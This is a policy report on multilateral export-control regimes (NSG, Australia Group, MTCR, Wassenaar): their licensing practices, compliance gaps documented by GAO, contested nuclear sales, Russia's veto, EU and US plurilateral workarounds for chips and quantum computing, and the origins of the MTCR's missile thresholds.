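# Voluntary Supplier Regimes for Dual-Use Technology: How Well They Work, How They Are Bypassed, and Whether AI Chip and Cloud Suppliers Could Use the Model

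## What are supplier regimes and what do their members promise?

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that coordinate their national export controls without a treaty. The four main regimes are the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG); the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons; the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR); and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which deals with conventional arms. Their members agree on lists of sensitive items, require companies to get a licence before exporting anything on those lists, and tell each other which licences they refuse. Many listed items are dual-use, meaning goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

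### Why exporters act together

A government loses little civilian trade when it refuses to sell missiles. Machine tools and lasers are harder to restrict because several countries make them and most buyers are manufacturers with no interest in weapons.

Britain ran into the problem in the 1970s with inverters, electrical devices with common industrial uses, in lifts for example. A few types also suit the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history of the NSG based on British archives, officials in London knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy some. In 1978 they decided to stop British sales under British law. But they believed that firms in five other countries (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland) made suitable inverters, and that firms in six more might. An official in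 the Department of Trade doubted that the control would do much against proliferation and worried about its effect on non-nuclear trade. Britain therefore asked the other governments to follow its example. Some slowly adopted controls on dual-use items over the following years, with very uneven coverage. Britain never approached a third group of countries that might have made the inverters, which included China, India, the Soviet Union and Brazil.

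A state that restricts exports alone loses the order to a supplier elsewhere. If all the suppliers refuse together, none gains at another's expense, and the buyer must find a new source, build the item or go without. Fair competition is therefore part of the agreement. Reitmann (2025) describes the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) as a common standard for countries that compete for the same markets, and the NSG (2026) lists a "level playing field" among the benefits of its guidelines.

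### The four regimes

India's nuclear test of May 1974, which drew on Canadian and American technology, led the United States to call the main nuclear exporters together. They soon agreed on a "trigger list" of nuclear items that members would export only under safeguards, meaning inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Because France refused, they did not agree to require full-scope safeguards, which cover all nuclear facilities in the buyer's country and not only those that use the imported item. After 1977 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) did not meet again until 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme revived it. Only in 1992 did it make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply and add a list of dual-use goods. Stewart concludes that the NSG was incomplete until then. Any verdict on its record should take into account that, for most of its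 first two decades, it had no common control on the kind of goods that Pakistan was buying.

The Australia Group began in 1985, after a UN investigation of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War found that both countries had obtained precursor chemicals and materials from Western states. The seven largest industrial democracies founded the MTCR in 1987 out of concern about nuclear-capable missiles, and in 1993 its members extended it to delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. Wassenaar began in 1996, replacing CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states withheld technology from the Soviet bloc.

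The member counts below come from *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a teaching text from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. The entries for China and Russia follow a June 2026 backgrounder from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and those for India follow the membership table in Brockmann's *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (2019).

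| Regime | Prompted by | Purpose | Members | China | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | India's 1974 nuclear test | Keep nuclear trade from contributing to nuclear weapons | 48 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia Group (1985) | Chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War | Keep exports from contributing to chemical and biological weapons | 42 states and the EU | No | No | Yes |
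| MTCR (1987) | Missile programmes of the 1970s and 1980s | Limit the spread of missiles and drones able to deliver such weapons | 35 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | End of CoCom | Openness and restraint in trade in conventional arms and related dual-use goods | 42 | No | Yes | Yes |

India thus belongs to every regime except the NSG, which was created in response to India's own nuclear test. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, attributes the NSG's refusals to admit India to its position outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). China, by contrast, joined the NSG in the 2000s but not the other three regimes. It applied to them, but according to SIPRI, members had doubts about its export record, the applications stalled, and China's own interest declined.

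### One licence application, step by step

When a toolmaker in an NSG member state receives a foreign order for a machine tool, it first checks the machine against its government's control list, which sets out the items that need an export licence. Governments take most of the entries from the regimes, and many combine the four regimes' lists into one. The entries contain technical thresholds so that only the models most useful to a weapons programme need a licence.

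If the machine is above the threshold, the toolmaker applies to a national authority for a license, since no regime has its own licensing office. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Energy handles nuclear technology and assistance, and the Department of Commerce handles dual-use goods such as this machine, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* leaflet.

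The application includes an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares who will finally use the machine (the end user) and for what. Officials compare the statement with intelligence and information from other members, since people who buy for weapons programmes falsify such papers. The check depends heavily on knowing who the customer really is, which would also be difficult for sellers of AI chips and computing power. For missile technology, members have agreed to weigh five factors, listed in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*: whether the recipient seeks weapons of mass destruction, what its missile and space programmes are for and can do, how much the item would add to its means of delivering such weapons, how credible its stated purpose is, and whether the sale would conflict with a treaty.

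If the officials refuse the export, their government sends the other members a denial notice. The notice has to arrive quickly. The chair of one regime told the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that even a month's delay gives a buyer ample time to find another source. Yet only Wassenaar had set deadlines, according to GAO's *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002). Its members were to report denials within 60 days for the more sensitive dual-use items and summarize the rest every six months.

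The buyer then approaches a toolmaker in a second member state. Officials there find the notice, and under the no-undercut rule they must consult the first government before approving a similar export. The rule gives the first government no veto, although Brockmann reads it as committing the second state to refuse in most cases. Wassenaar members have not accepted this rule, so they may approve the sale first and inform the refusing member afterwards.

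GAO learned that officials in Australia, France and Japan sometimes talked exporters out of applying when a refusal was likely, so other members received no notice. A government that refuses a sale also can't easily tell whether another member has approved the same sale, because members of the NSG, the Australia Group and the MTCR report refusals to one another but not approvals. A State Department official defended this practice by saying that members are "self-policing".

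A buyer who knows the list can also order a machine that falls just below the threshold. Catch-all controls, which are meant for this case, require a licence for an unlisted item when it may serve a weapons programme. Either the authorities warn an exporter about an order, or an exporter who learns of a suspicious use has to tell the authorities, who then decide. The Australia Group made such controls a requirement for its members in 2002, and the MTCR and the NSG added catch-all clauses over the next two years. These controls depend on good intelligence, attentive exporters and how much an exporter has to know before they apply. GAO found that some governments had to prove that an exporter was certain of the weapons use, while in the United States suspicion was enough. Exporters in Belgium's two larger regions, Flanders and Wallonia, also need a licence as soon as they have grounds for suspicion,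 according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

### What binds, and whom

A court can punish a company that breaks national law by shipping a listed machine without a licence. But a government that approves a sale its partners consider wrong has broken only a political promise, and the regimes have no courts, inspectors or penalties to enforce it. When Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India in 2001, after 32 of the NSG's 34 members had declared the sale inconsistent with Russia's commitments, the others could only protest.

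The promises differ in strictness. NSG members have agreed not to supply trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state without full-scope safeguards, a condition that outsiders can check. MTCR members accept a strong presumption of refusal for complete missiles and their major subsystems, but judge components and materials case by case. Wassenaar members mainly promise to be open with each other and to act responsibly, and each decides for itself which buyers are a concern.

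Even after members agree to change a control list, they put the change into national law at different times. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) publishes changes on its website every year and sends them to the IAEA for official publication every three years. According to NSG slides from May 2026, each government chooses whether to act on the website version or the IAEA publication. The IAEA published the changes of 2023, 2024 and 2025 in April 2026, so one member state could have required a licence for an item added in 2023 more than two years before another did.

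Members make every decision by consensus, including whether to admit new members. Governments are more likely to carry out a rule they have accepted, and each can veto rules it dislikes, a protection that American officials told GAO they valued. But requiring consensus slows decisions. A list change usually takes two to four years, according to Brockmann, and a single member can block one altogether, as Russia has recently done.

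States outside a regime can choose to follow its rules, which is called unilateral adherence. The MTCR's *Membership* page lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents. An adherent applies the guidelines and the control list but has no seat at the MTCR, which does not have observers. It also receives none of the confidential information on buyers that makes a catch-all control usable. A state's status can be unclear. The Arms Control Association says China has adhered voluntarily since 2004, but the MTCR does not list China as an adherent.

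### Treaties, embargoes and Resolution 1540

Regimes are easy to confuse with the binding instruments around them. Under Article III.2 of the NPT, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), each party has a treaty duty not to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. A separate body of 39 governments, the Zangger Committee, works out which equipment the phrase covers. Inverters and machine tools fall outside it because they were not designed for nuclear use. The NSG's dual-use list covers such goods and so goes beyond the treaty.

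A UN Security Council embargo binds all UN members and names a target, usually to change its behaviour. The regimes' controls, by contrast, apply in principle to every recipient. Wassenaar members have repeatedly tried and failed to agree on naming countries of concern. The NSG achieves a similar result without naming countries, because a country that refuses full-scope safeguards in effect excludes itself.

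Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004 after the exposure of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, is the legal requirement most similar to the regimes' rules. It obliges every state to maintain "appropriate controls" against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. It leaves the details to governments, many of which borrow them from the regimes' lists. The resolution does not cover conventional arms, which make up most of Wassenaar's subject matter.

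### What it would mean for a regime to work

Few specialists expect export controls to stop a determined government. Brockmann writes that a state with even modest industrial capability can eventually obtain missiles or nuclear weapons despite them. Whether the regimes work therefore has to be judged by more limited effects. Fewer states may start or finish a programme. Those that continue may pay more or take longer, which leaves time for diplomacy or coercion. They may also end up with a worse product. A State Department official told GAO that the regimes had forced buyers to rely on older and less effective technology. Finally, the attempt to buy may expose the programme. British officials learned from Pakistan's search for inverters that it was pursuing enrichment by centrifuge.

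A refusal can succeed on one measure and fail on another. If it drives a buyer to use front companies, the programme becomes more expensive but may also become harder to detect.

In 2002 GAO found that neither the regimes nor any of the governments it contacted had set criteria for judging effectiveness, although all of them asserted that the regimes were effective. Officials proposed judging regimes by the timeliness of denial notices, the strength of no-undercut provisions, the number of participants, and complaints from countries the controls obstruct. Most of these criteria measure a regime's activity or orderliness, so a regime could do well on nearly all of them without affecting any weapons programme.

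Attributing an outcome to a regime is harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the regime, and regimes never operate alone. According to experts whom GAO consulted, the NSG helped persuade Argentina and Brazil to accept full-scope safeguards, but the two countries received wider access to peaceful nuclear cooperation in exchange, so it is unclear how much the refusal of supply contributed and how much the offer did. Sanctions often fall on the same states at the same time. A government may also abandon a weapons programme because a rival has become less threatening, and the result looks much the same as if it could not get the parts. Finally, suppliers mostly refuse the states that want weapons most, so a plain comparison of refused and supplied countries would make the controls look less effective than they are.

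Another difficulty is that much of the credit given to the regimes in the public record comes from officials who run the controls. One such official, the former head of Wassenaar's secretariat, told GAO that there had been "no spectacular results", though he thought matters would be worse without the arrangement. Claims about delay and poor substitutes are easier to test than claims about abandoned programmes, because an investigator can sometimes trace a late or inferior machine to the refusal of a particular part. A government's decision to give up a weapon usually has too many causes to be traced this way.

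## Do members keep to the rules and keep the control lists current?

Supplier regimes can slow a weapons programme only if their members keep their promises. Members are supposed to report the sales they refuse, consult before making a sale that another member has refused, respect the agreed conditions of supply and revise the control lists as technology changes. The best public evidence on reporting and consultation is an audit from 2002. The evidence on conditions of supply and the control lists is more recent, and much of it concerns a few large states.

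### The 2002 audit

Between August 2001 and September 2002, GAO examined how the four regimes worked in practice. It reviewed the denial notices on file and interviewed officials from eight foreign member governments and representatives of each regime. The State Department controlled GAO's access to documents, took months to release many of them, and declined to share its overdue reports to Congress on whether other countries were complying with arms control agreements, including the MTCR. The audit therefore provides stronger evidence about the regimes' paperwork than about members' compliance.

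GAO counted 951 denial notices across the four regimes, 66 percent of them from three countries. It could name only the United States, which had sent a large share, because the other names were classified. Depending on the regime, 45 to 65 percent of members had never reported a denial.

These figures don't show that members were hiding refusals. A small state that makes few controlled goods may receive few applications and never need to refuse one. Officials suggested this explanation to GAO but did not know whether it was right, and GAO had no access to other countries' licensing records. In 2000, a review of one regime's notices had recommended finding out why so few came in, but GAO saw no evidence that anyone had done so.

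GAO could check the records of only one government, the United States, and found gaps in its reporting. Between 1996 and 2001 the United States refused 27 licences for items on the Australia Group's list, for buyers in countries such as China, India and Syria, and reported none of them to the group. Fifteen involved chemicals that can serve as precursors for toxic agents. The State Department said it had no duty to report the refusals because the government had made them for reasons other than chemical or biological proliferation. Officials of the group's secretariat disagreed. The department's own documents also showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the 27 for chemical or biological proliferation concerns, and the department could not explain why the government had not reported those 13.

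The notices that members did send were often late. Wassenaar members met their deadlines only about 36 percent of the time between 1997 and 2001, though the exact percentage should be treated with some caution because the Wassenaar secretariat objected that any analysis would be flawed until it had entered all the notices in a new database. The regimes could also be slow to pass notices on. The NSG did so by electronic mail in two days on average, but the MTCR sent them out on paper once a month, which was long enough for a buyer to find another source.

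Members also put agreed changes into national law at different speeds. The European Union adopted Wassenaar's changes of December 2000 within three months, while the United States took 15 months to adopt them all. But the United States loosened its controls on high-performance computers before Wassenaar did. Wassenaar's threshold was 28,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), but in January 2002 the American government announced that exporters could ship computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to countries such as China, India and Russia without an individual licence. Several members accused it of acting unilaterally. Wassenaar raised its own threshold to the same level eight months later. Computing hardware was improving so fast that members could not agree whether to control it at all.

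The State Department replied that the audit had revealed no shortcomings "of nonproliferation significance". The reply has some merit, since GAO did not name a shipment that had reached a weapons programme because of a late or missing notice. But GAO pointed out that the regimes did not track how long members took to adopt list changes, so the department could not show that the delays had been harmless. The audit is 24 years old, and no comparable public count of denial notices seems to have followed it. Electronic systems have probably made the notices faster, but it is unknown whether more members send them.

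### Why undercutting is hard to detect

A missing notice matters because the no-undercut rule depends on members notifying each other. Suppose one NSG member refuses a licence to export a machine tool and notifies the others. A second member receives a similar application, skips the consultation and grants the licence. Because NSG members do not report their approvals, only the second government knows about both the refusal and the approval. The first government will learn of the sale only through its intelligence services, from an exporter who lost the order, or years later when inspectors find the machine.

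Wassenaar does collect reports of approvals for its more sensitive dual-use items. American officials told GAO that the reports were of little use for this purpose, because members sent them every six months and combined so many sales that nobody could identify a particular item or recipient.

In May 2002 the United States proposed that NSG members report approvals too, but other members worried about revealing their companies' commercial secrets. The State Department itself was divided. One of its deputy assistant secretaries called for more sharing so that members could monitor the no-undercut rule, but five days later, in a letter to GAO dated 16 October 2002, the department said it saw no use in sharing more information about approvals.

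The lack of reported undercutting is therefore poor evidence that members keep the rule. The limited indirect evidence suggests frequent disputes. Between 1998 and 2002, the United States sent at least 34 diplomatic protests to 11 regime members other than Russia, questioning whether their proposed exports were consistent with their commitments. The State Department could not tell GAO whether the protests had stopped the sales.

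### Three nuclear cases

Nuclear power reactors are far more visible than machine tools, so outsiders can see whether NSG members are supplying a country that lacks full-scope safeguards. The group has required these safeguards since 1992, but Russia, the United States and China have each put a relationship with a favoured customer ahead of the rule.

McGoldrick's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* calls the 1992 rule's two exceptions significant loopholes. A "grandfather clause" exempts supply commitments that already existed. A safety exception allows exports essential for the safe operation of existing facilities under safeguards.

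Russia used both exceptions to supply India. In the late 1990s it justified a sale of power reactors by pointing to a 1988 cooperation agreement. McGoldrick objects that the agreement was a general legal framework and contained no commitment to supply anything. Hibbs (2017) recounts in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the United States asked Russia to document a commercial contract for the reactors. Russia did not, and the sale went ahead.

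Russia relied on the safety exception when it sent fuel to India's Tarapur reactors in 2001. The reactors were under IAEA safeguards, so the export met one of the exception's conditions. The claim that the fuel was essential for safety is harder to accept. Every reactor needs fuel, and if running short of it counts as a safety problem, the exception covers almost any routine delivery. Nearly all the other members rejected Russia's argument, and several sent formal protests. Russia suspended deliveries in 2004, so the protests may have had some effect. It invoked the exception again in 2006 and met little opposition.

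By then the United States was negotiating its own nuclear agreement with India, a plan the two governments had announced in 2005. American companies could not sell India reactors unless the NSG made an exception to its rule. Washington's legal position was the simplest of the three because it asked the group to change the rule instead of claiming that an old exception applied. The United States first considered proposing criteria for India to meet. According to Hibbs, the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell nuclear equipment to India, then insisted on an exemption for India alone, without conditions or criteria. Several members had reservations, but after American diplomatic pressure the group agreed by consensus in September 2008.

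The procedure was therefore correct, and the objection is to the decision itself. Apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, members of the NPT had given up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. India had done neither but now had access to the same trade. McGoldrick thinks NPT members have good reason to complain, although he thinks the exemption was neither the first nor the most serious assault on the safeguards rule.

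When China joined the NSG in 2004, it declared that it had supplied one reactor to the Chashma site in Pakistan and had just agreed to supply a second, under a 1991 cooperation agreement. In 2010 it told the group that it would supply two more, and that the same clause for earlier commitments covered them. The United States disputed this. The 1991 agreement was again a general framework, China had not mentioned further reactors in 2004, and it produced no earlier contract to support its claim. Pakistani officials had said in 2006 that more reactors were coming, but that China would not announce them until the American agreement with India had gone through. Hibbs reports that by 2017 the group as a whole was no longer pursuing the matter and China had extended its work to Karachi.

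China's argument was much like the one Russia had made for its reactors in India, and the members were no better able to answer it. McGoldrick notes that the NSG has no procedure for settling disputes about what its guidelines mean, or for penalising or expelling a member. He advised the other members to press China to ask for an exemption and then refuse the request, but they could not force China to ask.

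Still, all three cases concern civilian power reactors and their fuel. Technologies for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel are more dangerous because they can produce material for weapons. McGoldrick, writing after the Chashma plans became known, says that no NSG member had transferred these technologies since the 1970s to a state that did not already have such plants. Members have followed the guideline on these transfers better than the safeguards rule, even though it was vaguer and asked them only to "exercise restraint". The difference probably depends less on wording than on how much each supplier had to lose by making the sale.

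### The veto since 2022

A member government can keep all its existing commitments under the Wassenaar Arrangement and still block additions to the control list, because all 42 members must agree to each one. They hold one plenary meeting a year.

Russia was already using its veto before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Specialists told GAO in 2002 that Russia had blocked proposals for fuller denial notices and for more openness about deliveries of small arms. One government said that consensus came more easily in the Australia Group because Russia was not a member. Other states have also used their vetoes. China, for instance, has kept India out of the NSG, although the United States overcame most of the remaining resistance in 2016.

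The control lists have become harder to update since 2022. SIPRI reports that Russia has been vetoing new entries in all three regimes to which it belongs, and that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals. Members had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and many later adopted such controls on their own. The regimes do not publish rejected proposals, so outsiders have to infer much of what Russia blocked from these later national lists. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes Russia's behavior to its wish to keep its international status and to stop measures that could harm its economic or security interests.

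Members have still updated the control lists despite the veto. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members meeting in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025 updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The statement does not mention quantum computers or advanced chips. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

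Many of the recent changes loosened controls. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), which covers changes the regimes made up to April 2026, reports that the general power threshold for one class of industrial laser rose from one kilowatt to two, and that rechargeable battery cells now need a licence only at a much higher energy density. A member that dislikes new controls has little reason to veto changes like these. The Australia Group, where Russia has no vote, tightened its control on machines that synthesise DNA and added a chemical precursor. One year's changes are weak evidence, but they fit the view that the veto hinders additions more than removals.

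At their 2025 plenary, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) reaffirmed the relevance of its guidelines and control lists (Nuclear Suppliers Group 2026). SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes the regimes' list changes in 2025 as incremental. The lists are therefore current for older technologies, where members mostly adjust thresholds, but out of date for some of the newest ones.

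### Where Chinese membership stands

China makes many of the goods on the lists but belongs only to the NSG. It applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not admit it. According to Hibbs, by about 2015 China would not support India's entry to the NSG while the United States opposed China's entry to the MTCR. The United States was unwilling to drop its opposition because of alleged Chinese missile-related exports to North Korea and Pakistan.

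Sources disagree on whether China ever applied to join Wassenaar. SIPRI lists China's application as pending, but *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a South China Morning Post article carried by The Star, quotes a diplomatic source in Vienna as saying that China has "never actually applied". China and Wassenaar held five rounds of talks in the 2000s, the last in 2008. Members reviewed current applications at the December 2025 plenary, but the chair's statement does not name the applicants. No source reports that an admission is near, and any one of the 42 members could block one.

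Admitting China would bring a major producer of chips and drones under the common lists, but it would also give China a veto. When Wassenaar members review an item, one factor is whether buyers can get it from countries outside the arrangement. If China stays out, the case for keeping goods on the list weakens as Chinese companies make more of them.

China has borrowed entries from the Wassenaar list for its own controls, including some on drones. It also accuses "certain countries" of trying to turn the regimes into a new version of CoCom, the West's Cold War export control committee. SIPRI suggests that regime members review China's applications, hoping that closer contact would bring its controls back towards the common lists. It concedes that this is currently highly challenging.

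### Ways round the veto

When one regime member blocks a control, states that want it can still adopt it under their own laws. If several states adopt matching controls this way, without the consent of the whole regime, the controls are called plurilateral. For example, NSG members argued for years over stricter criteria for transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 2009, while the NSG was still deadlocked, the Group of Eight leading industrial countries, including Russia, agreed to apply the draft criteria for a year, and they renewed the pledge in 2010.

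In 2024 many Wassenaar members acted individually. France introduced national controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February, and Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway introduced or extended controls on advanced technologies later in the year.

On 6 September 2024 the United States gave such countries a reason to match its controls. It expanded its licensing rules for technologies such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, and created a licence exception that lets exporters ship to certain countries without applying for an individual licence. To qualify, a country must have equivalent controls on the technology in question, which it can adopt without a vote by any regime. CSIS counted eleven qualifying countries: Japan, Australia and nine in Europe. The exception covers 24 technologies, though not every country qualifies for all of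 them.

EU law sets one binding control list for all member states, and the European Commission explained in a January 2024 white paper that the controls generally derive from commitments that the member states or the EU have made in treaties and regimes. The Commission could not add items independently, except for cybersurveillance goods, so when Russia blocked an item at Wassenaar, it also kept that item off the EU list. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported that EU ministers called in May 2024 for work on a way to adopt controls "where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", in the words of the EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis.

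On 23 May 2025 the EU member states confirmed that they had accepted commitments to control the blocked items, even though Wassenaar as a whole had not. The Commission treated these commitments as a sufficient basis for updating the list without a new law, and did so on 8 September 2025. The additions, which included quantum computers and chips with very high computing performance, went into a new series of EU-only entries. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports, citing a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, that many experts see the update as a consolidation of the EU's powers over export controls.

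The EU has since repeated the procedure. The member states accepted further commitments in April 2026, and the resulting list takes effect on 20 November 2026. It extends the controls to more of the equipment for making advanced chips, and to some less powerful chips if they are designed for data centres and have enough computing performance for their area. Norway, which is outside the EU, is expected to copy the list, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

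Some officials and industry groups wanted to go further and form a "Wassenaar minus one", a coalition of the existing members without Russia. CSIS describes two ways to do this. Members could expel Russia, but Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, and creating one would need Russia's vote. Or they could leave and found a new regime, but many countries' laws refer to Wassenaar's lists, and European governments fear that China would see a new group as directed against it. Some members might also stay in Wassenaar with Russia, so the new group would lack them too. SIPRI observes that proposals for alternative bodies have gained little support. The licence exception and the EU list provide part of what the proposal promised without requiring any member to leave Wassenaar.

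### Speed, coverage and legitimacy

The new methods are faster than Wassenaar's. Adding a technology to Wassenaar's list can take up to three years, according to CSIS, and a vetoed technology may never be added. The EU needed 20 months to get from its white paper to its first list of blocked items, but it spent most of that time finding a legal method. The second round will have taken about seven months from the member states' commitments to a binding list.

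The United States and the eleven countries that CSIS counted make up fewer than a third of Wassenaar's members, and the group does not include India or South Korea. How much this narrower coverage matters depends on the product. A few governments can be enough to control the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, because one Dutch company supplies them. For a product that many countries make, a dozen states face the difficulty that Britain had with inverters in the 1970s. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members of Wassenaar but have adopted controls similar to its lists. It is unclear whether they would copy a shorter-lived list from a smaller group as readily.

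Differing national lists create gaps even inside a coalition. More than half of the EU's member states have added their own controls to the common list. Goods move freely within the EU, so a company can send an item from a country that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there. The Commission warned of "an incoherent patchwork". The 2025 update closes such gaps for the items it covers, which is an advantage over separate national action.

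Countries with equivalent lists may also make different licensing decisions. The American exception depends on whether a partner has a matching control, but a partner could have that control and still approve sales that the United States would refuse. GAO found such differences among regime members in 2002, even though they shared the same lists and at least had a system of denial notices.

The loss of legitimacy is harder to measure. SIPRI argues that the regimes' controls are accepted because they apply to all destinations and rest on shared security reasons. It worries that controls aimed at particular rivals weaken this acceptance, and cites the United States' use of its controls as leverage in trade talks with China and China's restrictions on critical mineral exports in response. This criticism applies less to some plurilateral controls, such as the EU's additions, which name no target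 country and follow proposals that Wassenaar members had discussed at length. A buyer in China may not see much difference, but a government deciding whether to copy the EU's list might see one.

The plurilateral lists also depend on the regime that they bypass. Governments could later adopt similar controls on quantum computers, chips and additive manufacturing because they had already worked through the details together at Wassenaar. That work needs experts from the main producing countries. According to SIPRI, the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025. If the largest members stop taking part, the smaller coalitions will have to do the technical work themselves or rely on whichever government writes its list first.

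## Have missile controls slowed the spread of missiles?

Other governments usually notice when a state starts testing ballistic missiles, so outsiders can count missile programmes more reliably than they can count undercut sales. By 2012 far fewer countries were trying to build long-range rockets than in the 1980s, as the MTCR's founders had wanted. The regime's contribution to this decline is less clear, because the Cold War ended soon after the MTCR began, and many of the states that gave up missiles also faced less danger than before or received something in return.

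### Two categories and a threshold

The MTCR's guidelines divide missile technology into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. It also covers their major subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets, and the plants that make them. Space launchers are included because much of their technology could also be used in a missile. Category II covers less capable missiles and a long list of dual-use equipment, materials and technology that could help someone build a Category I system.

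Members start from a "strong presumption to deny" any Category I export, whatever its purpose, and judge Category II exports case by case. They may approve a Category I export only rarely, and only after the receiving government gives binding assurances (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*, 2022). They have agreed not to export Category I production plants at all until further notice, because a buyer with its own plant can become a supplier.

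The two numbers, 500 kg and 300 km, come from a Pentagon working group that met on 3 June 1983 to define a missile able to carry a nuclear weapon. Richard Speier, who helped negotiate the regime, described the meeting in a history quoted in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. A staff member of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg, and the group settled on 500. It based the range on Korea, the smallest theatre where it expected such missiles to appear. A missile there would need a range of about 300 km to be launched from well behind the front line and reach targets well beyond it. The group suggested prohibiting exports of complete missiles, whole factories and possibly major subsystems, so that a buyer would have to assemble a missile from smaller parts.

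The payload limit was cautious, since a first nuclear weapon would probably weigh closer to 1,000 kg, as Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, a critic of the regime, argues in Arms Control Today's *Looking Back* (2007). *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) traces the range limit to the performance of the Soviet Scud missile, but Speier took part in the negotiations, so his different account is probably the better guide. The threshold covered the Scud in any case, but this made little difference because about a dozen countries already had Scuds in 1987 and the Soviet Union was outside the regime. According to Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* (2012), the negotiators had given up on stopping the Scud's further spread before they announced the MTCR.

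After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for several of its missiles. Such warheads can weigh much less than 500 kg. Members therefore extended the presumption of denial to missiles of any size if they judge that the buyer intends to use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They also began to require licences for all missiles with a range of at least 300 km, regardless of payload. Since then, officials have had to assess what the buyer wants a missile for as well as what it can do, and the buyer's purpose is much harder to establish.

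### Condor II

Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were jointly developing a ballistic missile called Condor II when the MTCR began. They ended the joint project in 1990, and most lists of the regime's successes include Condor II.

Sidhu writes that before 1987, Argentina and Iraq had obtained missiles or missile technology mostly from the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies, which founded the MTCR, and from other Western countries. Karp writes that the worst exporters of the time were Western European countries willing to sell Iraq larger booster engines. The founders could therefore obstruct the project by refusing licences to their own companies, and a supplier regime should work best under those conditions.

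*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) lists the end of Condor II among the results of diplomacy built around the MTCR's standards. But each of the three partners also had its own reasons to leave. Argentina's domestic politics had changed and its region had become safer. Egypt was receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid, had a "cold peace" with Israel, and chose to challenge Israel's nuclear and missile capability through diplomacy. According to Sidhu, Iraq left because it was starting an ambitious missile programme at home. Dismantling that programme took a major war and several years of UN inspections.

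Iraq's departure from Condor II is hard to count as a success for export controls, since Iraq continued its missile work elsewhere. Egypt's decision was partly due to American money, which would have given Washington influence with or without the MTCR. Argentina best fits the view that the controls worked. It gave up the missile, joined the MTCR in 1993 and joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Even Sidhu accepts that the technology embargo contributed in the strongest cases. It is unclear how long Condor II would have lasted if Western companies had been free to supply it.

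### The programmes that stopped

Condor II was one of several missile programmes that ended in the regime's first two decades. The table shows the main cases that Spector credits to diplomacy based on the MTCR, alongside other circumstances that he, Karp, Sidhu, and Alberque and Wright mention.

| State | What it gave up | Other circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Two missile programmes, early 1990s | Changed domestic politics, safer region, American help with space launch |
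| South Africa | A ballistic missile and a related space launcher, 1994 | Changed domestic politics, safer region, American support for MTCR membership |
| Taiwan | A space launcher with military uses, 1990 | Later built advanced cruise missiles |
| South Korea | Offensive missiles with a range of 300 km or more, 2001 | Later built advanced cruise missiles; the United States lifted all limits in 2021 |
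| Libya | Its Category I missiles, 2003 | Changed domestic politics, safer region; destruction incomplete until after 2011 |
| Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia | Category I missiles, 1990s and early 2000s | Soviet collapse, wish to join Western institutions |

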